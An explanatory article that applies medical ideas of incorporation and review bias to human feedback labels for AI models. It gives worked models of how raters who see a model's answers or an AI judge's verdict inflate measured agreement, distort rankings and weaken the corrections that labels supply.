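# When human feedback labels are contaminated by the model being evaluated

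## How a test is judged against a standard, and how the two can mix

People supply labels, ratings and comparisons to train AI models and to measure how good the models are. A label can check a model only if the person giving it judged independently. Often that person has already seen the model's answer or is correcting the model's draft, so the label partly repeats the output it should be checking. Medical researchers have known about this problem in studies of diagnostic tests since the 1970s, and much of what they learned also applies to AI models.

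The clearest medical example is troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle dies. Hospitals measure it in patients with chest pain. To learn how well a new troponin test detects heart attacks, researchers compare its results with cardiologists' final diagnoses. But cardiologists base those diagnoses partly on troponin, so the test is being judged against a standard that already includes it. First10EM's *Incorporation bias*, an entry in an online catalogue of research biases, points out that using a different brand of troponin test for the diagnosis does not remove this overlap. According to the review *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* (2017), no independent test can define the common type of heart attack without troponin.

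### The two-by-two table

Delgado Benito, Ramos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Troponin in a Prehospital Blood Sample and Risk Scores*, followed 333 adults in Spain whom ambulance crews had attended for suspicious chest pain. The crews drew blood at first contact, and a laboratory measured the troponin later. Within 30 days, 82 of the patients had died, had a heart attack or undergone an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The researchers' event rates for three troponin bands imply the following counts at a cut-off of 780 nanograms per litre.

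| | Event within 30 days | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin at or above 780 | 68 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 98 |
| Troponin below 780 | 14 (false negatives) | 221 (true negatives) | 235 |
| Total | 82 | 251 | 333 |

The *index test* is the test whose accuracy a study measures, here the troponin test on the ambulance sample. The *reference standard* is the procedure used to decide what counts as the right answer, here the record of what happened to each patient. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines the reference standard as the best available method and reserves the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors.

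*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 68 of 82, or 83%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative, here 221 of 251, or 88%. The *diagnostic odds ratio* combines the two. Among patients with an event, the odds of a positive test are 68 to 14, or about 4.9. Among patients without one, they are 30 to 221, or about 0.14. The ratio of the first to the second is about 36. A useless test has a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means a more accurate test. Glas (2003) presented this ratio as a single indicator of a test's performance, and medical researchers often use it to measure how much a fault in a study's design inflates its results.

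All of these figures depend on which column each patient is in, and the reference standard alone decides that. Suppose the people deciding the outcomes had seen the ambulance result and let it settle the doubtful cases. Some patients with high troponin would move from "no event" to "event", which turns false positives into true positives. Some with low troponin would move the other way, from false negatives to true negatives. If ten patients moved in the first direction and five in the second, sensitivity would rise to 90%, specificity to 92%, and the diagnostic odds ratio from 36 to about 98. The blood test would be no better than before, and only 15 of the 333 patients would have a different label.

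In the actual study, nobody treating the patients could see the ambulance result, because the laboratory produced it after the episode. Troponin was still part of the diagnosis, because cardiologists used an international definition of heart attack that calls for raised troponin, which the hospitals measured with their own tests. The researchers also counted 157 patients as free of heart attack without further review, because they had normal hospital troponin and no other sign of a coronary event.

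It is hard to say how much this inflated the result. The outcome included death, which does not depend on how anyone reads a blood test. Troponin also did no better on heart attack alone, the outcome whose diagnosis relies most on it. A randomly chosen patient with an event had a higher troponin level than a randomly chosen patient without one about 92% of the time for the combined outcome, and about 90% of the time for heart attack alone. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the heart attack comparison puts patients who died or needed a procedure for other reasons into the group without the outcome. *Clinical performance of the next generation Elecsys Troponin T high-sensitivity Gen 6* (2026) describes plans for a larger study of a newer test, in which the committee that settles the diagnoses does not see the new test's results. The investigators still accept that some risk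 of bias remains, as in every study of a new troponin test.

### Incorporation bias and review bias

The names for these faults go back to a 1978 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Ransohoff and Feinstein. They warned that a test may look more effective than it is unless doctors interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently. Their examples were two tests that had proved disappointing, the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infections. They thought better studies might have prevented the early optimism about both. But they blamed badly chosen patients as well as the lack of independence, so these examples don't isolate the effect of the lack of independence.

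*Incorporation bias* is the error that arises when the index test's result forms part of the reference standard. Sometimes the definition of the disease itself includes the test. In the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, Newman and Kohn (2020) cite a common definition of acute pancreatitis that requires two of three features, one of which is a high blood level of the enzymes amylase or lipase. If a study uses this definition to measure how well amylase detects pancreatitis, a high amylase result already meets one of the two required features. Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, describes the same error in studies of prostate-specific antigen that included the antigen level in their criteria for prostate cancer.

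More often, the test influences the reference standard through someone's judgement. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, observe that the two are usually independent when the reference standard is death or another laboratory test. That independence is lost when a physician uses the test to reach the diagnosis. *Review bias* is the error that occurs when the person applying the reference standard knows the index test's result.

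Some writers distinguish review bias from incorporation bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, illustrate review bias with a study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins after dye is injected. The venogram is a separate image, and the ultrasound is not formally part of it, but a radiologist who knows that the ultrasound was positive may search the venogram harder for a clot.

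Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, put review bias under incorporation bias. They sort the faults of accuracy studies into five groups: incorporation bias, two forms of verification bias (which concern who receives the reference standard, and which one), errors in the standard itself, and an unrepresentative range of patients or results. In incorporation bias, the classification of patients depends partly on the index test. This can happen when the standard is an expert's opinion and the expert has seen the test result, because the expert can take the result into account even if no rule makes it part of the standard. The effect is also the same as when a rule does include it, with sensitivity and specificity both coming out too high.

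The separate names still mark one practical difference. Anyone can read a written rule and see where the test enters, but when an expert has merely seen the test result, the weight they gave it is unknown. One expert may ignore the result, and another may let it decide the judgment.

Kohn and colleagues took their main example of review bias from a study with another purpose. In *Rapid Measurement of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide*, Maisel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2002) examined whether this peptide, a hormone the heart releases under strain, could identify heart failure in 1,586 patients who came to emergency departments short of breath. Two cardiologists decided from the medical records who had heart failure. They did not know the hormone level, but they had a radiologist's reading of the chest X-ray, and a normal X-ray could help confirm that a patient did not have heart failure.

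Among the ordinary clinical findings in the study, an enlarged heart on the X-ray agreed with the cardiologists' decision most often (81%), ahead of a history of heart failure (75%) and crackling sounds in the lungs (69%). Kohn and colleagues conclude that this shows only how much weight the two cardiologists gave to heart size. That is a little too strong, because an enlarged heart is a real sign of heart failure and would presumably have agreed fairly well with judges who hadn't seen the X-ray. But the study doesn't separate how well the X-ray detected heart failure from how much it influenced the cardiologists. The hormone test agreed with their decision in 83% of patients, and that figure deserves more trust because they never saw the hormone level.

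Mistakes in a reference standard can also make a test look worse than it is. If the standard errs for reasons unrelated to the index test, the study will count some correct test results as errors, and Kohn and colleagues note that the test's apparent sensitivity and specificity then fall. This is called *conditional independence* because, given the true answer, an error by the test makes an error by the standard no more likely. Kohn and colleagues consider it the less common case. More often the test and the standard err on the same patients, as when a disease is so mild that both miss it, and the estimates then generally come out too high. An expert who relies on the test result also breaks conditional independence, even where the two would otherwise have erred independently, because the expert will tend to be wrong where the test is wrong.

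A flawed study can still support a conclusion if the direction of its bias is known. Worster and Carpenter discuss a study that assessed X-rays and CT scans for detecting faulty brain shunts in children. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeons had almost certainly looked at the images. The images still performed poorly, so their real accuracy was probably even worse, and the unfavourable conclusion stands. An excellent result from the same design would have been much harder to interpret. This reasoning assumes that people lean towards a result they have seen. A doctor who distrusts the test might lean away from it, and Catalog of Bias allows for estimates that are too low as well as too high.

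### How human labels train and test AI models

Chatbot developers rely heavily on labels called preference comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers, usually both written by a model, and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices because choosing between two answers is quicker and more consistent than writing a good answer or scoring one out of ten.

The comparisons then train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt with an answer and produces a single number, the reward. In the usual method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

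P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. The whole process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People judge only a small sample of the answers and the reward model scores the rest, so a systematic error in the comparisons can affect answers that no person read.

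Developers also use labels to measure how well models perform. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of tasks on which its answer matches the key. For some tasks the key needs no human opinion, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, much as a patient in a medical study either dies or survives. For many others, such as judging whether a message is abusive or a summary is faithful, the key records what annotators decided. Developers test reward models similarly, by counting how often they pick the answer that people preferred.

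Annotators can see a model's answer at several points. To save time, labelling software may fill in the model's answer for the annotator to confirm or change. An expert may edit a model's draft of the correct answer instead of writing one from scratch. A rater choosing between two answers may see which one an AI judge favoured.

### The model as the index test

In medical terms, the model, or its answer, is the index test, and the human label is the reference standard. A model that flags abusive messages fits the two-by-two table directly, with the model's decision in the rows and the annotator's in the columns. For questions with many possible answers, the table reduces to a rate of agreement, and the label still must not depend on the model's answer.

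Medical writers already treat some AI models as tests to be judged against a standard. Newman and Kohn appraise a contest in which 23 teams submitted 32 algorithms for finding breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. The algorithms and 11 pathologists who read the same images were the index tests. The reference standard was an expert pathologist's judgement where the cancer was obvious, and a chemical stain of the tissue otherwise. The best algorithm agreed with the standard almost perfectly. Newman and Kohn remark that if the standard was imperfect, the algorithm must have made nearly the same errors, as one would expect after training on labels that contained those errors. A model can therefore share its raters' mistakes even when no rater has seen its output. Applying the scheme to chatbots and preference comparisons rests on analogy.

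Machine-learning researchers generally use "contamination" for a different leak, in which a benchmark's answers get into a model's training data. The checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues has one question about whether the people reading the index test knew the reference standard's results, and another about whether the people applying the reference standard knew the index test's results. Contaminated human labels fall under the second question. A *blind label* is one a person gives without seeing the model's answer, and an *exposed label* is one given after seeing it. An exposed label is a *contaminated label* only if the person would have labelled the item differently without the model. Many exposed labels are not contaminated, because the person would have agreed with the model anyway, and it is impossible to tell from a single exposed label whether it is contaminated.

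A troponin study with a circular standard produces a figure that is too high, but it doesn't change the blood test. In AI, human labels often go back into training, where a label that repeats the model's mistake also trains the next model to make it.

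## What counts as contamination when the rater has to see the output

A radiologist can read a venogram without knowing the ultrasound result, and an annotator can label a message as abusive without knowing what a model decided. But a person judging whether a chatbot's answer is correct must read the answer, and a person choosing between two answers must read both. If reading a model's output were enough to contaminate a label, almost all human feedback would count as contaminated and the term would be useless. The information a study can hide from its raters depends on what it is testing, which varies with how it collects labels.

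### Five ways of collecting labels

| The rater's task | Index test | Reference standard | What the study could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an item, with the model's label suggested | The model's label | The rater's label | The suggestion |
| Judge whether a model's answer is correct | The model's answer | The rater's verdict | The model's name and stated confidence, but not the answer |
| Choose between two outputs | The outputs, or an AI judge's choice between them | The rater's choice | The models' names and the AI judge's choice |
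| Edit a model's draft into a reference answer | Any answer later scored against that reference | The edited draft | The original draft |
| Check an AI judge's score | The judge's score | The score after the rater's corrections | The score, but not the answer it rates |

When software suggests a label, the annotator could do the task without seeing the suggestion, so this case is closest to review bias in medicine. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to mark the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines. Only some of the workers saw GPT-4's suggested themes. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from workers who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels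 from those who had.

Someone judging whether an answer is correct has to read it, but a study can still hide which system wrote it. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), in which AI models graded answers about solar-cell materials, replaced the systems' names with random codes. But most batches held answers from a single system, so a grader could still have noticed that system's style.

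Another option is to write an answer key beforehand and count only the answers that match it as correct. The model then has no influence on the standard, but the key may leave out good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, among 624 answers to open-ended questions, matching against a key wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key was incomplete. Wrong rejections make a model look worse than it is. The paper also describes 26 answers that a dataset's key-based labels marked wrong but annotators judged correct. The annotators had presumably read those answers before judging them, so a plausible wrong answer may have persuaded them in some cases.

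When raters choose between two outputs, the index test depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a developer wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer, the outputs themselves are under test, and the study can do little more than hide the chatbots' names and shuffle the order of the outputs. If the developer wants to know how well an AI judge predicts people's choices, the index test is the judge's choice, which raters don't need to see.

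In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from anonymous chatbots, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the website also showed the rater GPT-4's judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. If a study counted the changed choices, agreement would rise from 85% to about 90% without any improvement in GPT-4. The website did not ask raters who agreed with GPT-4 to reconsider, so changed choices could only raise agreement. Medical researchers use the term *discrepant analysis* for rechecking only the items on which the test being evaluated and the reference standard disagree.

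People often make reference answers by editing a draft. For *MMTE* (2024), a test of how well software translates metaphors, native speakers edited the outputs of four translation models, and a panel of experts picked the best versions. The edited text is the standard for every system scored against it, including systems the editors never saw.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The study used three answer keys for the same 360 sentences, one made by correcting a person's analysis and the other two by correcting each parser's output. Against the key based on the person's analysis, the Turbo parser analysed 82.3% of words correctly and the RBG parser 82.1%. Against the key based on Turbo's output, Turbo scored 89.2% and RBG 84.9%. Basing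 the key on a parser's output therefore raised that parser's score most, but it also raised the other parser's. The correctors did not know whether a draft came from a person or a program, so hiding the source did not prevent the bias.

Scoring against an edited draft can also penalize a better model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Amazon with human corrections of translations from older systems. People who correct a translation keep much of its wording, so a newer model can lose points for a good translation that uses different words. The team therefore decided not to score its models against the corrected translations.

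Checking an AI judge is easy to confuse with judging an answer, because the rater reads the same answer in both tasks. When the rater is checking the judge, the judge's score is being evaluated, so the rater needs to read the answer but doesn't need to see the score. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* criticises the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the score and changes it only if they disagree. It warns that people tend to approve the score without much scrutiny. Developers often give the corrections back to the judge as examples, so the judge learns from labels that it influenced.

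### The answer, the verdict and the rater's own view

Three conditions are easy to confuse when a rater has to see the output: the rater sees the object they are judging, sees a model's verdict on it, or has no independent view of the right answer.

Seeing the output is usually harmless, and a rater has to look at it, as a pathologist has to look at tissue. A factual answer, such as the total of a sum, is a special case because it also gives the model's verdict on what is correct. A poem carries no verdict on its own quality, so a study can show raters the poem without showing them an AI judge's opinion of it. Reading outputs can also change the standard raters apply. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites Shankar and colleagues (2024), who found that people revise their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the outputs they happen to see.

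Researchers can measure the effect of a verdict alone by keeping the object the same and adding or removing the verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this with eight AI judges, which graded responses with and without information about an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when they had that information. The shifts ranged from about a tenth to seven tenths of a standard deviation, though these sizes may not carry over to human raters.

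The lack of an independent view matters most for factual answers. In one example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, two chatbots had to count the whole numbers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One correctly answered 19 and the other answered 20. The researchers told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, but it copied the working of the wrong answer, including the mistake, and declared that chatbot the winner. When they asked GPT-4 the same question separately, it answered 19. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem before seeing the chatbots' answers and use its own solution as a reference when grading. Its failure rate was 15% with this method, compared with 70% under the default instructions, which did not tell it to solve the problem first.

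*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of a judge with no answer key. The judge works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is grading. Suppose there are k possible answers, the judge's own answer is right with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, then:

- it accepts a correct answer with probability c
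- it accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1)

If a judge solves four-option questions correctly 70% of the time and accepts only answers that match its own, it will accept 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. This calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that the answer under review does not influence the judge's own solution. GPT-4 broke that assumption when it copied the wrong working from the answer it was judging, and a judge that does this will accept far more than 10% of wrong answers. The calculation also leaves out cases where checking is easier than solving, such as an answer in the wrong units.

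Other work on AI judges also suggests that an independent answer is important. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that AI judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that removing the detailed marking criteria made no measurable difference when AI graders still had the official answer. Removing the official answer too made their scores unreliable and too high. Human raters who don't know the subject are probably in a similar position. Hiding the model's name or confidence does little for them, because they have no opinion of their own for that information to bias.

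When raters have to read an answer, it helps to compare their verdict with the one they would have given if they had first worked out the answer alone. A difference between the two isn't always a mistake. *SoK* notes that an expert can recognise a defensible answer that no answer key included, and reading that answer improves the expert's judgement. Wrong answers help to distinguish learning from undue influence, because a rater who learns from the output will accept more correct answers, while one who simply goes along with the model will also accept more wrong ones.

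### If a preference has no truth to miss

Some labels have no single right answer. In the parser experiment, Berzak and colleagues asked new judges to compare the answer keys wherever they differed. The judges preferred the human-based version 74% to 85% of the time when a corrector had approved an analysis that only one parser produced, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had produced it. Many of the labels the parsers influenced were therefore about as good as the ones they replaced, though they still raised the parsers' scores.

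Schroeder and colleagues likewise accept that a shift towards the model may not be a problem in itself, since annotators can be inconsistent. They worry more about cases where the model uses a label in a different sense. On the theme "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's F1 was 0.20 against blind labels and 0.76 against exposed ones. If GPT-4 used the theme in a different sense from the crowd, the annotators who followed it were labelling a different concept under the same name.

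It is harder to call a label contaminated when it records a preference. Suppose a rater sees that an AI judge favours one of two poems and then sincerely prefers that poem. If the label is only meant to record what the rater prefers, it seems accurate. The preference they would have formed alone may not be their real one either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that people often construct preferences on the spot, in which case a preference formed without seeing the judge's choice also depends on the setting. The AI judge may even have given the rater a good reason to change their mind.

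Research on film recommendations suggests an answer, because enjoyment of a film is almost purely a matter of taste. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that people rate films closer to the prediction on the screen, whether or not it is accurate. People learn nothing true about their own taste from an inaccurate prediction, so better information cannot explain the whole effect. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, describe displayed predictions as contaminating the feedback users later give the system. *Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015) adds that a recommender may look more accurate than it is if researchers test it on choices that its own recommendations influenced.

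These researchers don't need to know a person's one true preference, because a recommender has to predict how someone will react to a film. A rating that moved towards the displayed number is a poor record of that reaction. The problem may not be visible in the ratings alone. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) observes that, without strong assumptions, any single rating is as likely to be genuine as to come from the system's influence.

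The same reasoning applies to chatbots, whose users normally see an answer without an AI judge's opinion beside it. If a developer collects preferences to predict what those users will like, a sincere preference that depended on the judge's opinion can still be a wrong prediction. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between preferences that vary because people weigh real considerations differently and preferences that vary with features a model should not learn, such as wording or the order of the options. The judge's opinion seems to belong in the second group, at least when it is shown without reasons. The objection still applies to labels that are not meant to predict anything.

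### Three roles for annotators

Whether a preference label can be wrong depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under *evidence*, they give independent information about facts, which may include what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public. Two of Coyne's examples make good test cases: whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine, and whether it should sound excited or neutral.

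Under extension, a contaminated label is an error if it moves away from what the designers would have said. If the designers want a neutral tone and an AI judge sways a rater towards an excited one, the label is wrong, and the designers can find this out by labelling a sample themselves. In the dose example, the designers presumably want whatever is medically correct, so the label is wrong if the dose is wrong. Exposure could also improve labels, since an AI judge that follows the designers' instructions closely might bring careless raters nearer to the designers' view. Those labels would be good for training, but they would still make the judge appear to agree with people more than it does.

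Contamination is most clearly harmful when labels are used as evidence, which is the role Coyne recommends for the dose. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five adopt the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the developer really has one opinion rather than five. The developer can't detect this from agreement between raters, because a shared suggestion makes them agree more.

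When raters judge tone, their labels are evidence of how many people like each style. Suppose 60 of 100 representative raters would prefer the neutral tone on their own, but 15 of them switch after seeing an AI judge's choice. The developer will conclude that 45% of the public prefers the neutral tone, which is 15 points too low even though all 100 raters reported their preferences honestly.

The objection is strongest when the raters have the authority to decide the question. If a representative panel has the right to choose the chatbot's tone, its choice settles the matter, and no further fact could make the label wrong. But a vote cannot make a dose safe, so the panel could at most decide whether the chatbot should give advice about doses at all.

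Contamination can still undermine the panel's right to decide. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are independent of the designers, and that designers destroy this independence when they select annotators for agreement or overrule them. A verdict from the designers' own model could have a similar effect, though Coyne does not discuss that case. But a panel that hears an AI judge's reasons along with opposing ones may still make a legitimate decision, as legislators do when they take advice. Its vote would bind the developer, but would be poor evidence that the AI judge agrees with the public, because the judge influenced the vote.

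## How large the bias should be: a worked model

Exposed labels inflate a model's score by an amount that depends on how often raters follow the model and how often they would have agreed with it anyway. A simple model of copying combines these two rates in one formula. Figures without a named study are calculated from assumed accuracies, not measured.

### The copying model

Suppose that a rater who has seen the model's answer to an item adopts that answer as the label with probability λ, and otherwise gives the label they would have given without seeing it. The simplest version assumes that λ, the *adoption rate*, is the same for every item, whether the model is right or wrong.

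Let A0 be the share of items on which the model agrees with blind labels, and A1 the share on which it agrees with exposed labels. When the rater copies, agreement is certain. When the rater doesn't copy, the chance of agreement is still A0. Together these give:

A1 = λ + (1 − λ)A0

Subtracting A0 from both sides gives the inflation:

A1 − A0 = λ(1 − A0)

For example, suppose blind labels disagree with the model on 260 of 1,000 items and λ is 0.3. Copying removes 30% of those disagreements, or 78, so agreement rises by 7.8 percentage points. Copying doesn't change the labels on the other 740 items, because the rater would have agreed with the model anyway. The inflation therefore also equals the share of contaminated labels.

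The same adoption rate inflates agreement more on tasks where people and the model often disagree. If λ is 0.3, agreement rises by 15 points from a blind rate of 50%, but by only 1.5 points from a blind rate of 95%, because there is less room for it to rise.

A developer who has both blind and exposed labels for similar items can work backwards to the adoption rate:

λ = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

If agreement is 74% with blind labels and 87% with exposed ones, λ is 0.13 / 0.26, or 0.5. A negative λ would mean that raters lean away from the model. Small samples give very rough estimates. With 200 blind and 200 exposed labels and blind agreement of 74%, a true λ of 0.3 could easily produce an estimate from about 0 to 0.5.

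The formula applies to rates of agreement and not to other scores, such as the F1 that Schroeder and colleagues used.

### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

A model's agreement with human labels differs from its accuracy because people make mistakes too. In this example, half the items in a yes-or-no task are truly "yes". On both kinds of item, the model is right 80% of the time and the raters are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model and a blind rater agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%), so they agree 74% of the time.

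Both parts of this calculation appear in published work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same sum to work out how often two AI models would agree by chance. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas for a medical test judged against a standard that makes independent errors. With these numbers, the formulas give an apparent sensitivity and specificity of 74% each, when the true values are 80%.

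Blind labels therefore make this model look six points worse than it is. Copying pushes the figure the other way.

| Adoption rate λ | Labels that are correct | Model's measured accuracy (true value 80%) | Model's mistakes that the labels catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 74.0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 76.6% | 81% |
| 0.23 | 87.7% | 80.0% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 81.8% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 87.0% | 45% |

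The two biases cancel when λ is about 0.23, because copying then removes 6 of the 26 points of disagreement. The measured accuracy happens to be right, but the labels are worse than blind ones and miss almost a third of the model's mistakes. A developer who used them to find where the model fails would be misled.

The diagnostic odds ratio changes much more than the accuracy does. Its true value here is 16. Blind labels give an estimate of about 8, and exposed labels give about 20 when λ is 0.3 and about 45 when λ is 0.5.

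Medical statisticians have formulas that can correct for raters' mistakes when labels are blind, because blind labels understate accuracy by a predictable amount. In the example, measured accuracy under blind labeling equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times true accuracy, so subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 turns 74% back into 80%. If the developer applies the same correction to exposed labels, it turns 81.8% into about 90%, and 87% into about 96%, because it removes the understatement that partly offset the inflation but leaves the inflation in place.

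*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested two such corrections on simulated patients. When the test and the standard erred independently, the better correction recovered the test's true accuracy well, except when the disease was very rare or very common. When the errors were correlated, both corrections failed. In one of the correlated cases, the test had 80% sensitivity and specificity and the standard had 90%, as in the example. Raters who copy a model create this kind of correlation, so these corrections are unsuitable for labels from people who saw the model's answers.

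### When contaminated labels are more accurate

Copying swaps some of the rater's answers for the model's, so the effect on the labels depends on which of the two is more often right. If h is the rater's own accuracy and m is the model's, the share of correct labels is:

(1 − λ)h + λm

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula for people who receive AI advice, with separate rates for adopting correct and incorrect advice. If the two rates are equal, it reduces to the formula used here. Copying then makes labels worse when the model is less accurate than the raters, as in the first example, and better when the model is more accurate.

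Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and the raters 85%. If raters copy the model's answer half the time (λ = 0.5), the share of correct labels rises from 85% to 90%. The raters agree with the model 81.5% of the time when they can't see its answer and 90.75% when they can. The contaminated figure still understates the model's accuracy, and would overstate it only if λ were above about 0.73.

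In this case the exposed labels are more accurate than the blind ones and give a figure closer to the model's true accuracy. But a developer who saw only the 90.75% could not know this, because a model that is right 80% of the time, with raters who are right 90% of the time and an adoption rate of 0.64, would produce the same figure.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows that exposure can improve answers in practice. The tasks included science questions, fact-checking and spotting deception. Across the main test set, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items, and the majority answer of three to five people was right on 49.9%. On items where the AI was least confident, some people also saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

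Simple copying cannot produce that last result, because the formula averages the rater's accuracy and the model's, and an average cannot exceed both. The second suggestion and the explanations may have helped, but with only 122 test items, the small difference from the AI could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from items the AI got right, where people gained 17.4 points. On items it got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People mainly adopted correct suggestions and did not become much better at catching the AI's mistakes.

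Whether more accurate labels are better depends on how the developer will use them. The table applies the second example to 4,000 items, of which the model gets 3,800 right and 200 wrong.

| | Blind labels | Exposed labels, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong labels that repeat a mistake by the model | 30 | 115 |
| Labels that correct a mistake by the model | 170 | 85 |
| Labels that contradict a correct answer by the model | 570 | 285 |

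When this model is tested, the exposed labels reveal 85 of its mistakes instead of 170. They are probably still the better choice for training a different, weaker model, because they include a third fewer wrong labels.

If the labels are instead used to train the same model further, only those that disagree with the model can correct it, because copied labels repeat its existing answers. Of the 740 blind labels that disagree with the model, 170 are right (23%), compared with 85 of the 370 exposed labels that disagree (also 23%). Copying made the labels more accurate by adding answers the model already had, but it halved the number of useful corrections and made the remaining disagreements no more reliable.

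The kind of error also matters. A student model (one trained on the labels) may average out many of the raters' independent mistakes, because these are scattered across the data. Mistakes copied from another model are more likely to follow a pattern that the student can learn. Li and Cai (2026) find in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student that learns by a simple linear rule inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 after training on one group and 6 after training on the other.

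A new version of a chatbot can probably represent most of the previous version's mistakes, so it may inherit those copied into its labels almost in full. This is an inference from Li and Cai's result, which doesn't cover the nonlinear training that chatbots undergo, but it is consistent with experiments on language models. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two models differed more, so a model seems to learn less from labels that share its mistakes.

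### How a better model can lose its lead

Developers often care less about a model's exact accuracy than about which of two models is better. The first example had a model that is right 80% of the time and raters who are right 90% of the time. This example adds a second model that is right 84% of the time, with errors independent of both the raters' and the first model's. The raters see only the first model's answers.

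With blind labels, the rival scores 77.2% and the first model 74.0%. The raters' mistakes shrink the rival's lead from 4 points to 3.2, but the ranking is correct. If λ is 0.1, the first model scores 76.6% and the rival 76.5%. If λ is 0.3, the scores are 81.8% and 75.2%, so the worse model appears to lead by more than six points. The rival's score falls because the labels now contain some of the first model's mistakes, and the rival is marked wrong when it doesn't make them.

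A general formula gives the point at which the ranking flips. Let d be the rival's lead with blind labels, and D the share of items on which the two models give different answers. Where raters don't copy, the rival is ahead by d. Where they do copy, the first model scores 100% and the rival scores only when it gives the same answer, so it falls behind by D. The first model takes the lead when λD is greater than (1 − λ)d, which means when:

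λ > d / (d + D)

In the example, d is 3.2% and D is 29.6%, so the ranking flips once λ passes about 0.10. Close rankings flip more easily. A one-point lead between models that disagree on a fifth of the items disappears once λ reaches just under 0.05.

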